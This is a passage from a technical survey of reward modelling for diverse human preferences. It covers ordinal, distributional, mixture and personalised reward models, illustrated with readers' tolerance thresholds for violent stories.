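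A ranking gives several comparisons in one answer. The reader with a veto would rank y2 first, then y1, then y3 and y4 in either order. Since quality rises from y1 to y4, this order suggests a limit between 0.4 and 0.6, although distaste that grows steeply with severity could produce a similar ranking. Asking the reader to draw a line under the last acceptable story would make the limit explicit.

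### Ordinal reward models

Many datasets record how much better the preferred response is. Developers have usually turned these grades into numbers by hand. One method demands a larger score gap for stronger grades, by 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, while another multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead estimate from the data how large a gap each grade represents:

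1. The reward model scores both responses and takes the difference, d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).
2. Cut points divide the possible differences into intervals, one for each grade. Three grades in each direction and a tie require six cut points, from ζ₋₃ to ζ₋₁ and from ζ₁ to ζ₃.
3. The logistic function gives the probability of each grade. For "better", the middle grade in favour of y, it is σ(ζ₃ − d) − σ(ζ₂ − d).
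4. Training adjusts the reward model and the cut points together to make the raters' grades as probable as possible.

If the cut points are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and y scores 2 points more than y′, the model predicts "much better" 27% of the time, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20% and a tie 11%. The rater prefers y′ in the remaining 8% or so.

As in Bradley-Terry training, scaling up the rewards and cut points together can keep lowering the loss, so Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large cut points. Their most successful version also assumes that a grade means the same strength of preference whichever response it favours, so ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ.

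The researchers trained three language models on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. This version beat the best hand-set method in 7 of the 12 cases, with differences ranging from 4.1 points better to 3.9 points worse. The gain in predicting grades was clearer. The model came within one grade of the human label on 72.5% of 448 held-out comparisons, while the best result from fitting cut points to finished reward models was 48.7%.

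In another test, the average score gap on wrongly ordered pairs was 87% smaller than with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Some of this difference may come from smaller scores overall, because penalising the cut points also limits the scale of the rewards.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) grades each response separately instead of grading the difference between two responses. Its model predicts the probability of every rating a response might receive. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that a rating drawn for the first is higher than a rating drawn for the second. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" give parts of the rating scale a fixed meaning. Adding these labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. The "bad" part of the scale provides a rough zero point, but that point is the same for everyone.

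The cut points in Afsharrad and colleagues' model describe strength of preference, such as how large a gap makes raters write "much better". They do not show where anyone's threshold τ lies on the severity scale.

Suppose nine out of ten raters call y3 slightly better than y2, and the tenth, who has a veto, calls y2 much better. With the cut points above, the best-fitting scores for this pair alone put y3 ahead by 0.77. If the tenth rater had called y2 only slightly better, y3 would lead by 0.83, so the strength of the objection changes the gap by just 0.06.

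Sharing cut points also assumes that everyone uses the grades in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' data, judgments from one vendor's raters clustered around "better", while another vendor's raters gave more hedged answers. This may be because the vendors trained their raters differently, but the prompts also differed.

Instructions can also hide personal limits. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the grade a clear numerical meaning, but raters have to guess how many people would prefer the response. A rater who rejects any story with gore, but knows that most people enjoy it, would have to mark the gory story as better.

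### Recovering strength from each rater's own answers

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) groups comparisons by rater and sorts each group by a sign of how strong the preference is, such as a stated grade or a fast response. It then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. Because the method avoids comparing one person's grades with another's, a rater who writes "much better" about everything does not outweigh a more cautious one.

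On MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, using agreement among the raters improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 points. Using stated grades of preference strength improved it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and using response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues did not group comparisons by rater when they used agreement, because agreement is calculated across all the raters of a comparison.

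Agreement among raters is a poor measure of how strongly a minority objects. When nine raters prefer y4 and one has a veto on it, the disagreement makes the preference look weaker than a unanimous one, even though the rater with the veto feels more strongly than anyone else. The versions that sort each rater's answers separately therefore suit personal thresholds better, despite their smaller measured gains.

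### Choosing the next question

A developer can find a person's threshold with few questions by choosing each one based on the previous answers. Suppose there are equally good stories at every severity from 0 to 1, and the developer asks a rater, "Would you read this?" The first story has severity 0.5. If the rater accepts it, the next has severity 0.75, and if not, 0.25. Each answer halves the interval that contains the threshold, so five answers narrow it to 1/32 of the scale.

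With n stories at random severities, the average distance between the nearest stories on either side of the threshold is 2/(n + 2). Reducing this to 1/32 takes 62 questions.

A single wrong answer can make halving miss the rater's threshold. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all five are right only 59% of the time. Early mistakes can cause the largest errors. A rater with a threshold of 0.3 who wrongly accepts the story at 0.5 will correctly refuse the next four, and the search will end just above 0.5.

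Repeating the question at each step repairs most of the damage:

| Answers at each step | Total answers | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 59% |
| Three, taking the majority | 15 | 87% |
| Five, taking the majority | 25 | 96% |
| As many as needed for one answer to lead by two | About 12 on average | 94% |

The last method works well because it adds questions only where the answers conflict. Repeated questions should use different stories of the same severity, since a rater may remember an earlier answer. Real mistakes will be more common near the threshold, where they do less harm because the search still ends nearby.

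Flanigan and Si consider a few tens of questions per person realistic. That is enough for one kind of content, but not for many. Asking five questions about each kind that Does the Dog Die tracks would take more than 900 questions per person.

More general methods select the comparison expected to be most informative. In simulations reported in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) found that choosing pairs with the least predictable outcomes recovered rankings best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, choosing pairs expected to separate the items' estimated scores worked better. These results concern rankings, not thresholds. Jayasinghe and colleagues also cite a warning that adaptive pairing inflates standard measures of reliability, so it is a good idea to set aside some randomly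 chosen questions for testing.

### Sparing raters upsetting material

The most informative questions can also be the most unpleasant. Halving shows a rater an average of 2.5 stories past their threshold, and the first may be far past it. For example, a rater who stops reading at the first drop of blood would first see a story at 0.5.

It is kinder to start with mild stories and move up until the rater refuses. The figures below assume that raters answer without error and that thresholds are spread evenly over the scale. Each method narrows the threshold's location to 1/32 of the scale.

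| Method | Average questions | Average stories past the threshold | Furthest past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Moving up in steps of 1/32 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Moving up in steps of 1/8, then 1/32 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 0.125 |

The two-stage method avoids the worst exposures and adds fewer than two questions. Very small steps also make mistaken refusals more likely. With a 10% error rate, a rater whose threshold is near 0.5 has about an 80% chance of wrongly refusing a milder story before reaching it, so refusals need checking with a second story.

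Raters should be able to skip a story after reading a short description, and the dataset should record the skip. If sensitive raters drop out instead, the people who remain will have higher thresholds than the population, and no reward model can learn the limits of those who left from the remaining answers.

Asking people to state their limits in words avoids the exposure altogether, and a single sentence such as "no torture and no harm to animals" can cover several kinds of content. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities first, then using comparisons to estimate how much each priority matters. They also suggest asking for the reasons behind some choices, which may reveal priorities that people forgot to mention.

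People can describe limits that they cannot express by comparing responses. A reader may enjoy an occasional gory story but object if every story is gory, so whether one response is acceptable depends on the others. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from choices between two responses to one prompt, however many choices the developer collects.

A developer still needs to check stated limits, since a rater who says "never" may accept exceptions, as people often did in the interviews about protected values. The developer also has to work out what severity each rater means by a word such as "torture". Asking raters about written descriptions of scenes can settle some of this without showing them the scenes. If the developer never tests beyond the stated limits, raters who overstated theirs will miss some stories they would have enjoyed, but they will not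 have to read the ones they asked to avoid.

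## Distributional and mixture reward models

Labels like these can show where the raters' thresholds lie, but the finished system will also serve people who never rated anything. A developer who knows nothing about an individual user can still model how much users vary. One approach predicts the spread of people's scores for each response. Another divides the raters into a few types and learns a reward function for each type.

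### A distribution of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled training follows the Borda count, propose distributional preference learning as a partial remedy. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of scores, which describes how the response's utility varies with anything the dataset doesn't record, including who the rater is. The spread does not vanish as the dataset grows, because it comes from these unrecorded differences rather than from uncertainty due to a small sample.

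In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean μ(y) and a standard deviation sd(y) and treats the utility of y as normally distributed. When a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

L = −log Φ( (μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻)) / √(sd(y⁺)² + sd(y⁻)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The model can express a split vote by bringing the two means together or by widening the spreads.

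The categorical version uses n evenly spaced utility values, u₁ to uₙ, and predicts the probability p(uᵢ | y) of each. Its loss is

L = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | y⁺) · p(uⱼ | y⁻) · cᵢⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. This version suits thresholds better, because it can put 90% of the probability on a high value and 10% on a very low one.

Both versions draw the two utilities independently, but a person judges both responses with the same threshold. In the running example, independent draws from the correct distributions for y3 and y4 would have y4 winning 90.5% of the time. It actually wins 95% of the time, because nobody accepts y3 and rejects y4.

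To measure how much the hidden differences matter across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the explained variance:

r² = Var[μ(y)] / (Var[μ(y)] + E[sd(y)²]).

If everyone agrees, r² is 1. If one person in ten has a soft cutoff at 0.5 with λ = 6, the true r² for the four horror stories is only 0.31.

In the synthetic test described earlier, the population splits into two hidden halves at 0.8. Distributional learning gave responses beyond that point a wide spread of possible rewards, so a developer could see that people disagreed about them.

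The researchers then trained models on HH-RLHF. The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two together. The categorical version had values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the objectives lowered r² in both versions, but 0.53 came from mixed data in the first and from the harmlessness labels alone in the second. A developer can therefore use one version to compare datasets, but cannot treat a particular r² value as evidence that objectives conflict.

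### Scoring by a low quantile

A developer can protect minorities by scoring each response with a low quantile of its distribution instead of the mean. In the running example, a tenth of people give y4 a utility of −100, so its 5% quantile is −100. The 5% quantile of y2 is 2, so y2 wins. If the minority were only 4% of the population, the 5% quantile of y4 would be 4 and y4 would win.

The quantile therefore determines how large a group must be to block a response. Once the group scores the response below the alternatives, a stronger objection has no further effect, so nobody gains by reporting −1,000 instead of −10.

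Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the 1% quantile on the prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The figures show how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

| Model trained on both kinds of label | Scored by the mean | Scored by the 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | – |
| Mean-and-variance | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 13.4% |

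Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.4% to 66.4% for the mean-and-variance model and stayed at 66.2% for the categorical model. Both distributional models did worse than ordinary training when scored by the mean, so the improvement came entirely from the cautious scoring.

Because the normal distribution is symmetric, it makes this caution less precise. Suppose that 90% of people give one story a utility of 4 and 10% give it −2. Another story gets 2 from 90% of people and 8 from the rest. Both have a standard deviation of 1.8, and the normal approximation puts their 1% quantiles at −0.8 and −1.6. The second story ranks lower even though nobody objects to it, because a few people's enthusiasm raises the standard deviation as much as rejection would.

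### Fixing the scale with anchors

Comparisons do not fully determine a mean and a variance. If 90% of raters prefer y4 to y2, the difference between the means must be 1.28 times the combined standard deviation. A difference of 1.28 with a standard deviation of 1 fits this result as well as a difference of 12.8 with a standard deviation of 10.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove the general result that adding a constant to every mean changes no predicted choice, as with Bradley-Terry scores, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Because raters compare only responses to the same prompt, the constant and the multiplier could even vary from prompt to prompt. Such changes preserve the ranking of a prompt's responses by a low quantile, but they can change comparisons of spread between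 prompts and an r² calculated over many prompts.

Their remedy is to ask two further yes/no questions about single responses: whether the utility reaches a low anchor a₁, and whether it reaches a higher anchor a₂. If the shares of people who say yes are p₁ and p₂, and zₖ = Φ⁻¹(pₖ), then

sd(y) = (a₂ − a₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ(y) = a₁ + sd(y) · z₁.

Suppose the anchors are at 0 and 2, and 84% of people put a response above the lower anchor while 50% put it above the higher one. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both about 2. If "acceptable" defines the lower anchor, the scores also have a zero point, which comparisons lack.

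The formula depends on utilities being normally distributed, so it fails when some people veto a response. For y4, the same 90% of people have utilities above both anchors, so z₁ = z₂ and the standard deviation would be infinite. Describing one group that accepts the story fully and another that rejects it outright would require more anchors or a categorical distribution.

Fang and colleagues used scores from an existing reward model or a language model acting as judge, rather than from people, and divided the responses into low, middle and high to serve as anchors. With MultiPref as training data and one of the DeepSeek judges, the anchored model reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for ordinary Bradley-Terry training and 73.2% for a mean-and-variance model without anchors. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model scored 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%.

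Some of the gain on RewardBench probably comes from the judge's knowledge of quality, which the other models never received. One judge's label also contains no information about how people differ, so the experiment does not test whether anchors recover human disagreement, though it does support using them to train better reward models. In a best-of-N test, lower quantiles also picked responses that scored higher, but the scores came from another single reward model.

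### Two answers from the same rater

Neither version of distributional learning can tell lasting differences between people from random errors. Suppose that 90% of answers favour y4 over y2, and 90% also favour y4 over y1. There may be two types of people, with 90% always choosing y4 and 10% always rejecting it. Or everyone may prefer y4 but give the wrong answer 10% of the time. The pooled labels are the same in both cases, but the answers look different when the same rater answers both questions:

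| One rater's two answers | Two types, no errors | One type, 10% independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses y4 twice | 90% | 81% |
| Chooses y4 once | 0% | 18% |
| Rejects y4 twice | 10% | 1% |

About ten of every hundred raters in the first population would reject y4 twice, compared with about one in the second. A large difference remains even if both types sometimes make errors. With a 5% error rate in each type, 14% of pooled answers reject y4 and 9.3% of raters reject it twice. If errors were independent and occurred at the same pooled rate, only 2.0% of raters would reject it twice.

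The developer needs to know only that both answers came from the same person, not who that person is. But the errors in the two answers must be independent. Someone who misreads y4 and answers both questions in one sitting will reject it twice by mistake, so it is safer to ask on different days or to use two stories of similar severity.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) turns this idea into a measurement by having the same rater answer a question twice. In both populations, two randomly chosen raters disagree about y4 and y2 18% of the time. When one rater answers that question twice, the answers never differ in the population with two types, but they differ 18% of the time in the population with errors. The paper proves that the disagreement rate between raters minus the rate within a single rater is exactly the persistent part of the disagreement. A developer can collect repeats on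 a small subset and leave the rest of the data anonymous. Repeats do not show how many people have no preference either way, so the paper relies on letting raters abstain to measure that.

### Fitting a mixture of types

A mixture reward model assumes that there are K types of people. Type k has its own reward function rₖ and makes up a share wₖ of the population. For an anonymous comparison, the predicted probability is

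P(y ≻ y′) = Σₖ wₖ · σ(rₖ(y) − rₖ(y′)).

The survey of the Bradley-Terry model by Fang and colleagues describes such mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze". Linked answers make the problem easier. If rater i made several comparisons c, the likelihood of all those choices is

Lᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · Πc σ(rₖ(y⁺c) − rₖ(y⁻c)).

The product is inside the sum because a rater keeps the same type from one comparison to the next. Developers usually maximise this likelihood by expectation-maximisation (EM):

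1. Start with K reward models that differ from one another, and a guess at each type's share. If the models start out identical, they stay identical.
2. In the expectation step, use each rater's answers to calculate the probability that the rater belongs to each type.
3. In the maximisation step, retrain each reward model, weighting every rater's comparisons by the probability that the rater belongs to that type. Set each share to the average of those probabilities.
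4. Repeat the two steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose the majority chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the utilities in the running example, and the minority almost never picks y4. A rater who chooses y2 over y4 has a 48% chance of belonging to the minority, because majority members sometimes make that choice too. If the rater also chooses y1 over y4, the chance rises to 95%.

*Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) applies EM to DPO. The resulting method, EM-DPO, infers the types and trains a language model for each, without a separate reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains reward models but simplifies the expectation step by assigning each rater wholly to the type that best explains their choices. This works well when every rater has made informative comparisons.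 But a rater who has seen no straddling pairs may fit two types equally well, and assigning them wholly to either is then arbitrary.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the procedure on 60 raters, which GPT-4 simulated from written preferences. The raters formed two equal groups, and EM sorted them all correctly by the fourth round. They also trained a single reward model on two groups in different proportions. With equal groups, it predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42.0%, while accuracy for the first was 71.6%. The published EM test used equal groups, so it does not show whether the method would find a group one-tenth the size of the other.

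### When the data can identify the types

Anonymous comparisons are often compatible with very different populations. Suppose half the people in one population rank three stories A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another population, all six orders are equally common. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both populations. Full rankings distinguish the two populations, because B is always in the middle in the first but only a third of the time in the second.

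In the 2026 version of their paper, Chidambaram and colleagues argue that such "ternary" preferences are necessary. Raheja and Pochhi state the underlying result that, when raters vary and make only pairwise choices, finite data cannot identify the distribution of preferences, and that identification requires rankings of at least three responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds the qualification that pairwise labels are insufficient without additional structure.

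One way to provide such structure is to assume that raters fall into a small number of types. With two types and two yes/no questions, the answers provide three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: one type's share, and each type's probability of saying yes to each question. Three questions give seven numbers and seven unknowns. If the types differ on all three questions and each rater's errors are independent, the answers determine the shares and the probabilities. Further assumptions about the rewards can reduce the number of questions needed, so two comparisons per person are sometimes enough.

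No fixed number of yes/no answers per person is enough to distinguish every pair of populations. Suppose one population has two equally common types, who choose y4 over y2 30% and 70% of the time. In a second population, people's probabilities of choosing y4 are spread evenly from about 15% to 85%. Both populations produce the same pattern of answers when each person answers two or three times. Four answers per person would separate them, but other pairs of populations would still look alike.

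Knowing the rater types in advance helps more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that even minimal information about raters improves on standard training, and that with feedback from every type, a method can learn the language model that maximizes the average reward.

### Serving the worst-off type

After fitting a mixture, a developer who can release only one language model must decide how to weigh the types. Chakraborty and colleagues maximise the average reward of whichever type is worst off:

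maximise over π: minₖ E[rₖ(x, y)],

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. At each training step, their algorithm finds the type with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model in that type's favour. A type's share of the population has no effect on the result.

With 50 test prompts and GPT-4 as judge, the two groups' win rates against the starting model were 57.5% and 60.0%. A single reward trained on equal amounts of data from each group gave 56.0% and 52.0%. When one group supplied ten times as much data, the single reward gave 55.1% and 45.1%. With the equal split, which is the fairer comparison, the second group's win rate was still eight points lower under the single reward.

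This objective requires both types' rewards to share a zero point, which comparisons do not determine. Suppose the minority has a soft cutoff with λ = 6, so its rewards for y1 to y4 are 1, 2, −3 and −2. The rule then chooses y2, which gives both types 2. Adding 10 to all the minority's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but the majority now has the lower reward for every response, so the rule chooses y4.

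EM-DPO uses a different rule that avoids this problem. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it minimises the largest regret of any subgroup. Regret is the difference between the best outcome a type could have had and the one it gets, so the arbitrary constants cancel. In the example, the minority's regret is 4 points under y4, and the majority's is 2 points under y2. If the model can vary its output and there is no other penalty, it minimises the largest regret by writing y4 a third of the time and y2 otherwise. Each type then has an average regret of 4/3 points, but people in the minority still see a story past their threshold a third of the time.

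Both rules also give small clusters a lot of influence. If EM puts a few careless raters in their own type, that type counts as much as any other, so a developer should use repeated items to check that its members answer consistently. *MPO* (2025) objects to the worst-off rule because balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and training several reward models takes a lot of compute. It proposes combining preferences in a post-processing step that needs less compute.

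### Learning without types or rater identities

A developer who wants only the average utility may not need a mixture. *The Sign Estimator* replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with one that is lowest when the model predicts as many choices as possible correctly. It recovers the order of mean utilities if people's deviations from the mean are symmetric, so that being 3 points above average is as common as being 3 points below. When utilities are linear in a response's features, the error in the estimated direction shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons.

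The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people based on long interviews with real ones. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences was 63° with standard training and 41° with the sign estimator, and disagreement with the average person's choices fell from 12% to 8%. The sign estimator also beat EM, although EM used information about which answers came from the same person. EM with two types improved on standard training, but it did worse with three or five types than with two. Each simulated person had made only five comparisons, so EM had little evidence for sorting people into types.

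Thresholds that only a minority has are not symmetric. In the running example, most choices favour y4 over y2, so the sign estimator ranks y4 first, although the mean utility of y4 is −6.4. The estimator also fails on the paper's example against standard training, in which 70% of people value an option at 1 and the rest value it at −M, with M at least 3. The option's average value is negative, but it wins 51% to 53% of choices against an alternative worth 0.

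*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) uses anonymous comparisons to identify preferences that a new user might hold. The method represents each option as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected option's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. When people disagree about speed, for example, some differences point towards faster driving and others towards slower driving. Each direction and its opposite become possible preferences, and a new user's answers to a few comparisons determine how much weight each one gets.

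This is consistent with the identifiability results. The crowd data show the directions in which people disagree, but not the types of people or how common each type is. The new user provides the linked answers.

Kalra and colleagues tested the method only on simulated driving and robot tasks, with users who each cared about one objective. In a robot-arm task with four goals, it predicted new users' choices with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for a single reward model. In a kitchen task with four possible jobs, accuracy was 72.2%, but the resulting robot completed the user's preferred job only 4.6% of the time, compared with 66.1% for a version that knew the raters' identities. The method's rewards are weighted sums of features, so they can represent a sharp threshold only if one of the features already changes sharply there.

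### Can a few types represent continuous thresholds?

If thresholds are spread evenly over the severity scale, there are no natural types, and a mixture has to cut the scale into intervals. In the earlier example with q = 4s and λ = 6, suppose that these intervals are equal in length and that the developer knows every user's type. The developer gives each type the story with the highest mean utility for its members, which is the story whose severity is at the bottom of the type's interval.

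| Number of types | Average utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| One per person | 2 |

Five types therefore recover most of the benefit of knowing everyone's threshold. This result depends on each type's cutoff being at the cautious end of its interval, which ordinary training does not guarantee. If the developer instead gives each type a story from the middle of its interval, half of all users get a story past their threshold, however many types there are, and the average utility is −1.

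The number of types also grows quickly with the number of kinds of content. Five intervals each for gore, slurs and cruelty to animals make 125 combinations, so 1,000 raters would give an average of eight raters per combination. Fewer types would be enough if people who are strict about one kind of content also tend to be strict about the others.

A developer who assumes a common severity scale can estimate the distribution of thresholds without dividing people into types. If errors are rare, the share of people who refuse an otherwise good story at severity s is approximately F(s), the share whose threshold lies below s, so anonymous accept-or-refuse answers are enough to estimate it. But separate anonymous answers about gore and slurs give only the distribution of thresholds for each. Learning whether the same people object to both requires asking the same raters about both.

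## Fitting a reward model to each person

When the same people keep using a system, a developer can use their past judgments to score responses for each person separately. A personalised reward model takes the person's identity or past judgments as an input, so it can give y4 a high score for one reader and a low score for another.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with an example in which 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer another. A system that can't tell users apart can either always give the more popular response, which disappoints 49% of them every time, or choose in proportion to popularity, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that can tell them apart can give each user the response they prefer.

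Few people will make enough comparisons to train a reward model of their own, so the main designs share most of the model across people and fit only a small part to each person.

| Design | Shared | Personal | Judgments from a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features | Features computed from each response | A weight for each feature | About 30 comparisons |
| Ideal points | A map that places responses in a space | A point in that space | Enough comparisons to locate the point |
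| Sparse experts | Several scoring functions | How much each function counts | 5 to 50 comparisons |
| Latent code | An encoder and a scoring network | A short list of numbers | A few comparisons |
| Examples or a profile | A language model | Text in the prompt | 10 to 100 judgments, or a description |

### Shared features with personal weights

In the reward-feature design, person i's reward is a weighted sum of d shared features:

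rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁·φ₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂·φ₂(x, y) + … + wᵢd·φd(x, y).

A neural network computes the features φ, and each person's weights w describe how much they like or dislike each feature. Training fits the features and all the raters' weights together, using comparisons labelled with anonymous rater identifiers. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is reliable even with little data.

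Barreto and colleagues tested the design on 500 simulated users who had not contributed to training. Each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's choices, and after 30 it had adapted well. It also picked better responses than an ordinary reward model in best-of-N sampling, and the advantage grew as N increased.

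The researchers also fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model trained on pooled comparisons. This did not improve its performance. A developer who discards rater identities during training may therefore be unable to personalise the model later, because its features don't capture how people differ.

A reward feature can represent a soft cutoff exactly. If φ₁ is 0 up to a severity of 0.5 and 1 beyond it, a reader with τ = 0.5 and λ = 6 gets a weight of −6, and a reader with no threshold gets a weight of 0. But representing the cutoff of a reader with τ = 0.3 exactly requires a feature that jumps at 0.3.

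### Why a few features blur thresholds

Suppose we ignore quality and describe each person by a step function that is 0 up to their threshold and 1 beyond it, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model with d features can only approximate these steps with weighted sums of d shared curves, so we can ask how closely the best possible curves would fit them.

Principal component analysis gives the answer. At two severities s and t, the people who object to both are those whose thresholds lie below both, so their share of the population is min(s, t). The principal components of this function are the curves sin(πs/2), sin(3πs/2), sin(5πs/2) and so on. Each captures a share of the squared variation equal to 8/π² divided by an odd square:

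8/π² = 81%, 8/(9π²) = 9%, 8/(25π²) = 3.2%, …

The best single component therefore captures 81% of the squared variation, two capture 90%, and five capture 96%. These look like good results, but the approximation is worst where the threshold matters. For a person with τ = 0.5, the best fits are:

| Severity | True step | One component | Two components | Five components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
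| 0.40 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

With five components, about 87% of this person's remaining squared error lies within 0.1 of the threshold. If λ = 6, the person almost always picks a story at 0.48 over an equally good one at 0.52. The five-component model gives that choice a probability of only 77%, and the one-component model gives it 56%.

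The error falls slowly as components are added. Halving it takes about twice as many components, and capturing 99% of the variation takes about 20. The figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because they include how well it matches each person's average penalty, which can't be learned from comparisons. Excluding that average, the nth component captures 6/(π²n²) of the variation, so one component captures 61%, two capture 76% and five capture 89%.

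This limit comes from the number of features, so a bigger neural network doesn't remove it. If everyone's threshold were either 0.3 or 0.7, two features would be enough, but when thresholds are spread evenly, no small set of features can fit everyone exactly.

One remedy is to use features that contain steps. Suppose ten features jump at severities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. For a reader with τ = 0.53, their weighted sum can match the true step everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.6. On average these features capture 96.7% of the squared variation, compared with 98.0% for the ten best smooth curves, so a developer who chooses features by average error alone would pick the smooth curves. But the step features confine each person's error to one narrow interval.

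Step features also need more data, because each new user requires fitting ten weights for gore, ten more for slurs, and so on. A model with τ as a parameter would need only one number to locate each threshold.

### Ideal points and sparse experts

PAL, a method by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), borrows an older idea from psychology that each person has an ideal point in a space of responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. PAL builds each ideal point by mixing a few shared prototypes, so a new user only needs to supply enough comparisons to estimate the mixing weights.

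A distance rule fits someone who likes a moderate amount of gore and enjoys a story less the further it is from that amount. It doesn't fit a reader who likes stories better the more graphic they are, up to a veto at 0.5 on a severity scale. This reader prefers a story at 0.48 to one at 0.2, so their ideal point must be above 0.34, the midpoint between the two. But they also prefer a story at 0.1 to one at 0.52, so their ideal point must be below 0.31.

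Placing responses in a space with more dimensions helps, but the limit on reward features still applies. If f(y) is the position of response y and aᵢ is person i's ideal point, the negative squared distance is

−|f(y) − aᵢ|² = −|f(y)|² + 2aᵢ·f(y) − |aᵢ|².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in comparisons. The first term is the same for every person. All the personal variation is in the middle term, which is a weighted sum of shared features.

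Sparse expert models combine several scoring functions, called experts, and a router weights them according to the prompt. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training makes the experts behave much alike, so they added loss terms that encourage the router to rely on few experts for each prompt, use all of them across prompts, and give them different roles. To personalise the model, they keep the experts fixed and adjust only the router.

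With sparse experts, accuracy on seven qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour, rose by about 14 points after five comparisons and by 25.8 points, to 72.1%, after 50. Ordinary experts gained only 9.6 points after 50. But each test targeted a single quality, and a person usually cares about several. On PersonalLLM, which uses reward model scores in place of users' preferences, sparse experts gained 2.5 points and ordinary ones lost almost one point.

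The router's only input is the prompt, so the experts' weights do not change with the severity of the response. For any one prompt, the reward is therefore another weighted sum of shared functions, with the same limit on how many thresholds it can represent. The router can still help when a person's threshold depends on the request.

### Inferring a latent code

In variational preference learning (VPL), a network called the encoder reads several of a person's comparisons and summarises them as a latent code z, a short list of numbers. A second network, the decoder, uses the code to score new responses. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train both networks by maximising

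E[log σ(r(y⁺, z) − r(y⁻, z))] − KL(q(z | the person's comparisons) ‖ p(z)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution over codes for this person, and p is a standard distribution shared by everyone. The first term improves when the code helps predict the person's choices. The second penalizes moving q away from p, so the encoder records a personal detail only when it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. A new user supplies a few comparisons, and the encoder produces a code without further training. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a version for language models in which the decoder is a small two-layer network.

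The limit on weighted sums doesn't apply to VPL, because the decoder can combine the code and the response in any way. In principle, the code could be the threshold τ, and the decoder could lower the score steeply when severity exceeds τ, so a single number would be enough to represent any threshold on the scale.

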